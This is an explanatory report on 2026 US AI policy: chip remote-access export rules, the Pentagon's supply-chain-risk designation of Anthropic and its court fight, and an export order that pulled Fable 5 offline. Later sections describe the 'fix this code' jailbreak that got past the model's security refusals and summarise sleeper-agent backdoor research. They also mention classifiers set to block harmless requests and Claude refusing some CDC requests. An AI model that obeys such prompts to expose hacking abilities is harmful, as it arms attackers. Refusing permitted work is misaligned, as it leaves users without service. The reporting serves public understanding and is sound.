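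Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rented out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, and US officials suspect that it also diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) summarises the Commerce and Justice departments' joint statement on the investigation. Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police. They also interviewed Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department later took over the case as a criminal investigation.

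Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. A listing would have required other suppliers to get a licence before selling to the company, and it does not depend on a conviction. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, Commerce delayed mainly for diplomatic reasons, not because it lacked the legal power to act.

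The affair became a public scandal when Jensen Huang admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He resigned as chief executive on 12 November. Nvidia's board first rejected his offer to return, then reinstated him on 23 November under pressure from Trump and Vice President JD Vance. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Some articles about the new chip rule call Huang the former chief executive because they were published between those dates. He was still running the company on 4 December, when AP published *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

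Trump said his administration had assured Nvidia that there were no national-security concerns about Huang's return, but the investigations were not over. Attorney General Todd Blanche had said in November that his department had not concluded whether Alice Huang was a spy and that the FBI was looking into her alleged ties to the Chinese government, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). The Justice Department has also subpoenaed Nvidia about possible smuggling, although a person familiar with the inquiries told NPR that investigators do not regard the company as a target, according to WBJB's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

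Huang testified to House committees in private on 1 December and to the Senate Banking Committee in public two days later. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reported that he told the senators "computers are being smuggled" into China with Nvidia's chips in them, but blamed companies several steps removed from Nvidia's customers. He said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

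Senators pressed Huang on a November 2025 interview in which he said Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed five months before that interview. Its staff had visited a Megaspeed data centre, where some employees did not want them to examine the systems. Huang testified that his general counsel had ordered the ban on sales to Megaspeed and that he could not recall when he learned of it, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He maintained that his earlier statements were truthful.

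Nvidia has since begun requiring customers to use software that tracks its chips. Singapore and Malaysia have opened their own inquiries into whether servers or chips went on to other countries. In Washington, the Banking Committee wants to know why officials did not act sooner, and Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December.

### The rule on rented computing

BIS announced an interim final rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, four days after Huang resigned, and it took effect on 19 November. The rule extends chip controls, which had mostly concerned where a chip went and who bought it, to who uses it over the internet.

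A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and those under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries besides Macau. The rule applies to data centres anywhere abroad, including in close US allies such as Japan and Germany.

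The threshold is lower than it sounds:

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,800 TPP per H100 ≈ 760 H100s

The Vanguard USA (2026) reported that TechCrunch reached a similar figure of about 750. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the limit. Nvidia's B200 scores about 36,000, so about 330 are enough. The Diffusion Rule would have let a company buy more than twice as much computing power without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

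If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach the Biden-era threshold of 10^26 operations, but roughly four months to complete a training run the size of DeepSeek's V3. The limit therefore rules out training the largest models on a single unlicensed cluster of H100s, but still allows a developer to train a model of V3's size.

BIS counts the computing power that restricted companies receive, not the data centre's total. A centre with 20,000 H100s could therefore rent 500 of them to a Chinese company without a licence. A company cannot avoid the limit by splitting a larger order between two sites that share work over a network, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres". Two unconnected sites could apparently each stay under the limit, although a developer would struggle to use them for one training run.

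Under the rule on rented computing, a company in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The licence requirement can also apply when a customer has no Chinese owner but trains a model for a Chinese company or supplies one to it. A data centre may therefore have to find out who its customers' own customers are.

Under export law, a supplier "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). BIS now also expects suppliers to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them, so a supplier that doesn't ask runs a legal risk. If the centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt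 before shipping.

If a data centre buys chips for European customers and signs up a large Chinese customer two years later, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. Whoever holds the chips at that point needs a licence, even if they had no part in importing them. According to National Law Review (2026), a supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about this.

**Existing contracts.** A data centre that already served restricted companies above the threshold has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to keep doing so. It must have the licence by then, so whether it can keep serving those companies depends partly on how quickly BIS processes applications. BIS will decide applications case by case and has threatened "future export restrictions" for those who miss the deadline, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final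 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The main exemption is for recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The data centre must supply the computing power only for that purpose, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify. The exemption is uncertain because, as Katten points out, the rule's introduction gives operators serving recommendation systems 90 days before they need a licence, which contradicts the exemption in the rule's text.

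American cloud companies get no exemption for their data centres abroad. But the licence requirement applies only when hardware leaves the United States or changes use in a foreign country, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia.

### The newly licensed countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. About 40 countries already faced such a requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt, but the exporter must send BIS monthly reports on what it shipped and to whom. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) notes that the first reports were due on 1 December, less than two weeks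 after the rule took effect.

Most law firms list only five countries, but Holland & Knight adds the United Arab Emirates as a sixth, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. The difference probably matters little for the largest buyers. In July 2026 the Commerce Department exempted the Emirati government and approved companies from needing licences for AI chips, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The companies include the Emirati firm G42 and American firms operating there, such as Amazon and xAI. It is safer for other buyers in the Emirates to assume that they need a licence.

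Chip designers also face new limits, because factories that make or package certain advanced chips need a licence to ship them unless the designer is on an approved or authorised list. Holland & Knight warns of immediate disruption for designers in Israel, who cannot get authorised status and so must already have BIS's approval to avoid the licence requirement.

### Who wrote the rule, and whether BIS had the power

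BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale took the wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed over whether to issue the rule. That fits Bessent's criticism of Commerce a few days earlier.

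The more serious question is whether ECRA lets BIS control rented computing. The statute covers exports of goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a chip receives none of these, as BIS acknowledged in its 2009 advice. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this power. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale points out that BIS would hardly have needed the bill if it already had the authority.

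BIS has a reasonable argument for new shipments, because it has long restricted exports based on how the recipient will use them, and renting computing power to a Chinese developer is a use of the chip. The argument is weaker for a foreign operator that bought its chips lawfully years ago and now signs a new customer. The chips don't move in that case, so BIS has to treat the change in customers as a "transfer".

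BIS also said that an older rule had always required a licence for chips bought on behalf of a Chinese company, or for a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. It urged anyone who had broken that rule to come forward. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "contestable". Data-centre operators must therefore decide whether to report as a violation an old contract that may have been legal, or stay silent and risk a penalty if BIS is right.

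Companies can send BIS objections to the rule until 19 January 2027, but it already binds them. Even an operator that thinks BIS has exceeded its powers needs a licence by 17 February to keep a large Chinese customer.

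## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, an American company that had refused its contract terms, a supply-chain risk. The designation drew on the Pentagon's control over its own suppliers, a different power from the chip controls that limit what American companies may sell abroad.

Until then Anthropic had been a favoured supplier. Intelligence and defence agencies had been using its model Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. These details, and much of what the public knows about the later negotiations, come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on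 Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic.

### The contract dispute

Anthropic gave military users more freedom than it gave commercial customers. The military could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing them.

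In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to put "any lawful use" wording into every department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

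The word "lawful" did not settle the matter, because the law leaves a lot open. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, agencies can already buy Americans' location records from data brokers, and a model could combine those records into profiles of millions of people. Amodei also objected to using Claude in autonomous weapons, saying it was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could be grave. No federal statute bans such weapons. A Pentagon directive requires human judgement over the use of force, but the department can rewrite it.

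Pentagon officials objected to a supplier having any say in military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei assured the department that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander who might need a vendor's permission during an attack has a real problem, even if the vendor usually grants it.

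### The ultimatum and the bans

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

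At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban covered Amazon and Google, which hold military contracts and offer Claude through their cloud services.

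Agencies began complying the same day. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the ban. Anthropic told the court that full enforcement could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. The Pentagon's entire explanation was a four-page memo by Michael. The next morning he emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

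### Whether the Defense Production Act could have compelled Anthropic

Hegseth never invoked the Defense Production Act (DPA), so no court has ruled on his threat to use it. An order for Claude Gov on its existing terms would have been the easiest to defend, but the Pentagon already had the model on those terms, and Hegseth wanted it without the two bans.

Because the bans were contractual, Anthropic would not have had to change the model. Under the Commerce Department's regulation on priority orders, a supplier may not impose worse terms on the government than on comparable customers, but it may turn down a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale", unless Commerce directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term, since its other customers also had to accept a usage policy and the military's was looser. The Pentagon could have answered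 that the phrase refers to matters such as price and payment, or asked Commerce to overrule the refusal.

Anthropic would probably then have argued that Congress wrote the DPA to let the government decide what companies supply and who gets it first, but not to rewrite every condition of a sale. The government's best reply would have been that the act gives the president broad power over allocation. A judge would have had few precedents to rely on, so the outcome would have been hard to predict.

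The Pentagon would have had a weaker case for making Anthropic retrain Claude to remove refusals that come from its training, because the company did not sell a model without them. Anthropic could also have argued that the First Amendment protects it from being forced to write code. Apple made that argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI found another way into the phone before the judge ruled on Apple's objections.

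### The two statutes

Hegseth designated Anthropic under both supply-chain statutes at once: the Pentagon's own, section 3252, and section 4713 of title 41. Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, lets the head of any agency exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases without going through the interagency council.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
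| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Purchases affected | Technology for national-security systems, such as those for intelligence, command of forces and weapons | The agency's information technology more generally |
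| What the official must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Advance notice to the company | Not required | 30 days, unless the official finds an urgent national-security need to act at once |
| Court that hears a challenge | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |

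Hegseth declared the matter urgent under section 4713 and gave Anthropic no advance notice. Neither statute let him order military contractors to stop all business with the company, and the government's lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory basis for doing so.

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington, because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts.

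### The first rulings

Lin ruled first, on 26 March, and temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. She called the Pentagon's conduct "Orwellian", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). Her injunction still allowed the Pentagon to choose another AI supplier by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

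On 8 April a panel of three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but described its interests as mainly financial. They weighed that harm against the risk of judges managing how the military obtains vital technology "during an active military conflict". According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the two rulings together meant that the Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of its contracts and defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the department, but other agencies could still buy it.

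Meanwhile, officials were taking an interest in Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, which the company announced on 7 April. News reports that month said that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. On 17 April, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials.

The D.C. Circuit panel that heard the case on 19 May was visibly split. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

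Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August and found for Anthropic on nearly every claim. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

### Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk?

The government's best argument is that a military has to be sure its tools will work when it needs them. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepted that courts may review national-security decisions but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

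Lin answered that section 3252 is aimed at covert attacks by hostile parties, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. If insisting on terms were enough, the Pentagon could designate any company it found stubborn as a supply-chain risk.

She also found that Michael had misunderstood the technology. He had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But a deployed model does not change on its own, and Anthropic could not access it to alter it or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, the company would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. The government offered no evidence against this account. It dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model.

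Tests cannot rule out hidden behaviour in an AI model. Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a model can behave normally until a particular trigger appears, and that standard safety training may not remove the hidden behaviour. But any AI supplier could in principle build such a model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies'. The case against Anthropic therefore depended on whether officials trusted the company.

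Katsas and Rao reached the opposite result under section 4713, mostly because of the word "manipulate". They held that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that a supplier can manipulate a product without intending harm. The ruling depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The judges said they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. They also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, so the two rulings do not contradict each other on this point.

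The majority cited Anthropic's role in training Claude, and the possibility that it could supply updates, as evidence of the risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority also cited past refusals by the model, although Anthropic had resolved those problems. In one known episode in 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version.

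The majority's reading of "manipulate" fits the dictionary, but it covers much normal business. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of a software company that could count as a risk because its updates might "manipulate" its product. A company that can cut off a customer for not paying might count too. Henderson argued in her dissent that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, because it ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

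Henderson's reading seems better. If any change to a product's function counts, it is hard to see why Congress listed sabotage and malicious functions separately. Congress wrote "any person" in section 4713 after using "an adversary" in section 3252, and the majority could reply that it presumably meant the newer law to reach further. But the change shows only that the person need not be an enemy, and is little evidence of what the person must do.

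### Less drastic options

Both statutes also require officials to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, so even a broad definition would not let them exclude every software supplier. Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could instead have stopped buying Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

Lin found no sign in the record that Hegseth had considered any alternative. He had signed a statement that none was available, but his notices to Congress lacked the discussion of alternatives that section 3252 requires. The government argued that ending Anthropic's own contracts would not keep Claude out of products from other contractors. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. But the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and a contractor could argue that the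 standard version of Claude is one, so the government's objection may have been valid.

The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. Anthropic said the designation had branded it a threat to the country. The majority doubted that the label had done much damage, noting that the company's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. The majority also said that ending the contracts for the same stated reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much. That claim is doubtful, since companies often lose contracts and no American company was known to have received this label before. The valuation is also weak evidence, because Lin's injunction had blocked most of the government's measures since March.

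### Retaliation and notice

Anthropic also claimed that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its public statements. Both courts agreed that the Constitution protects what the company said about AI safety and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company. They disagreed about whether the company's speech had caused the exclusion.

Lin relied heavily on the Pentagon's own explanation. Michael had written that the risk from Anthropic grew as the company dealt with the department "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth's announcement attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". The Pentagon had also accepted the same two limits for two years without calling them a security risk. Lin thought Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act made the stated fear of sabotage even less believable,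 because the government would be unlikely to force a suspected saboteur to supply the military.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Katsas looked at the order of events. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract in July 2025 even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons. Hegseth acted only after the company had refused his final terms. Katsas concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual". He gave the insults little weight because he thought such rhetoric was seldom a sound basis for judging whether an official action is lawful.

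The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Katsas had to consider only why the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic from its own purchases, and a failed negotiation is a plausible reason for that. Lin also had to consider why the president had banned Anthropic from every civilian agency and why Hegseth had told private companies to stop dealing with it. A contract dispute with the Pentagon is a much less plausible reason for those steps.

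Each opinion also has a weak point. Lin inferred from a government filing that Anthropic would have faced the same measures even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms, but Hegseth's ultimatum had offered the company a chance to avoid them by accepting. Katsas found no causal connection between the company's speech and its exclusion, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's complaint about the press. Anthropic's refusal probably started the dispute, and the publicity probably made the response harsher.

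On due process, Lin held that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and let it respond before acting. The company could then have corrected Michael's mistakes about how Claude works. She cited a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier involving Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. That court had required the Pentagon to notify a company before labelling it a "Chinese military company", unless officials could show a particular need for haste.

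The D.C. Circuit panel held that the Pentagon only had to give Anthropic a chance to object after the designation, because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. It treated the Pentagon's procedural failings as harmless, reasoning that an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. An official who expected imminent sabotage would not do that, and although one who was worried about the next version of the model might, there would then have been time to hear from the company first.

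### What remains in force

Lin made her order against the section 3252 designation permanent. On 3 September Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported. He was right, because Lin's case did not cover the section 4713 designation. In October the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* reported no further action in California.

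The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work. Civilian agencies can still buy Claude, and contractors can use it for other customers. In practice, it is hard to tell which uses are banned. The relevant contract clause bans the product "as part of the performance of the contract", and the National Law Review asks whether this covers an accounting or personnel tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports defence work. Contractors have received requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products, and some may drop them altogether to be safe, although Hegseth had no power to order this.

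Other technology companies worry about the precedent. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what can get them excluded. An AI developer that wants military customers now has a strong reason to accept "any lawful use" terms, even if it objects to a particular use.

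On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same panel or en banc, before all its active judges. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could cover almost any contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to accept, because the panel was the first appeals court to interpret the statute and read it so broadly. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November, and the designation stays in force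 while the judges decide.

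## The export-control order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The Pentagon's designation ended Anthropic's defence business but left it free to sell to everyone else. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so on 12 June it switched both models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

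### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was the public version. Anthropic trained it to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block a request or an answer that looks like hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

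Two people close to Anthropic said that officials knew the release was coming. One said that the company had notified the government several times and that nobody objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The other told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, as Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported.

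Mythos had already caused friction. Glasswing began in April with 12 American partners and then added about 40 more companies. Anthropic later gave officials a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, which the officials approved. Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 others. According to Herrera and Nolan's summary of Washington Post reporting, one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other outlets suggested it was SK Telecom, which denied any such link. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House first threatened export controls over a foreign Mythos user a couple of weeks before it imposed them. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency controls before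 Fable 5 came out.

### The Amazon report

Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a *jailbreak* for Fable 5, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, to review the researchers' report, and *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) summarises her findings. The researchers gave Fable 5 some code with known vulnerabilities. It refused to review the code for security issues, but wrote patches when asked to "fix this code".

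A model has to find a flaw before fixing it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate flaws. The researchers then manually turned Fable's output into scripts that tested the patches. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the jailbreak to White House officials and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. People familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he raised it during a call about something else. But *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

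### The 90-minute deadline

On Friday morning Bessent met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and others to decide what to do. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had shown Amazon's findings to the NSA and felt they had "proof". Amodei then joined three calls with about half a dozen officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and argued that the bypass was narrow. Bessent and Cairncross were not persuaded and urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily.

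Many news stories reported that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and several outlets had their own sources for this. *White House orders Anthropic to take down AI model Fable*, by Duncan, De Vynck and colleagues, cites two people familiar with the talks. But some accounts wrongly tie the deadline to Commerce's letter. The law firm Spencer Fane, for example, wrote that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with it. According to Axios's Anthropic source, officials set the deadline in a phone call at 1 p.m., more than four hours before the company knew of the letter. They told Anthropic to take both models down because of a "national security threat" and gave no details.

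That 90-minute deadline would have passed at 2:30 p.m., before Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It therefore applied to a demand with no clear legal force, and Anthropic did not meet it. The letter was binding and took effect immediately. Anthropic complied, and users lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had before the deadline. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company. A person close to Anthropic said that officials first asked for Amodei at around noon. Even by the official's account, less than a day passed between the government's first complaint about the jailbreak and an order backed by criminal penalties.

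Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, the instrument Commerce had used against Nvidia's H20 chip. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Foreign persons included Anthropic's own employees in the United States who were neither citizens nor green-card holders.

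The licence requirement applied only to foreigners, so on paper Americans could keep using Fable 5, and an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak. The requirement did not repair the safeguard. But officials had asked by phone for both models to be taken offline, and the requirement achieved that because Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones.

### How serious the weakness was

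David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei had declined when officials asked him to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying the administration then acted "reluctantly". He accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product before safety and argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was plainly serious.

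In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, in thousands of hours of testing before the launch. The company argued that narrow jailbreaks exist for every model on the market, so applying the government's standard consistently would halt all new releases.

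Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. More than 80 people had signed by 14 June and about 100 by the next day, including staff at Nvidia, Adobe and Google. The signatories agreed that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but wrote that "they are not uniquely good at these tasks". They also warned that the order took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were improving. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and ask for all its security bugs. He said that only the Mythos models could turn individual exploits into fully autonomous attacks.

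Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of June, reported more detailed tests. In them, Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the one exploit, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Moussouris and the letter's signatories had made the same point about other models. If Kimi could do this work too, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep the ability from foreign attackers.

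The administration had a better argument than Sacks's, which was that officials could not know that Friday afternoon whether some other phrasing would unlock much more of the model. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with safeguards added, and three ordinary words had got past them. Anthropic had also called models of that class too dangerous for the public. This was a good reason to pause the model for a few days of testing, but a weaker one for requiring a licence worldwide "until further notice". Anthropic's tests found that the jailbreak had not exposed any of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

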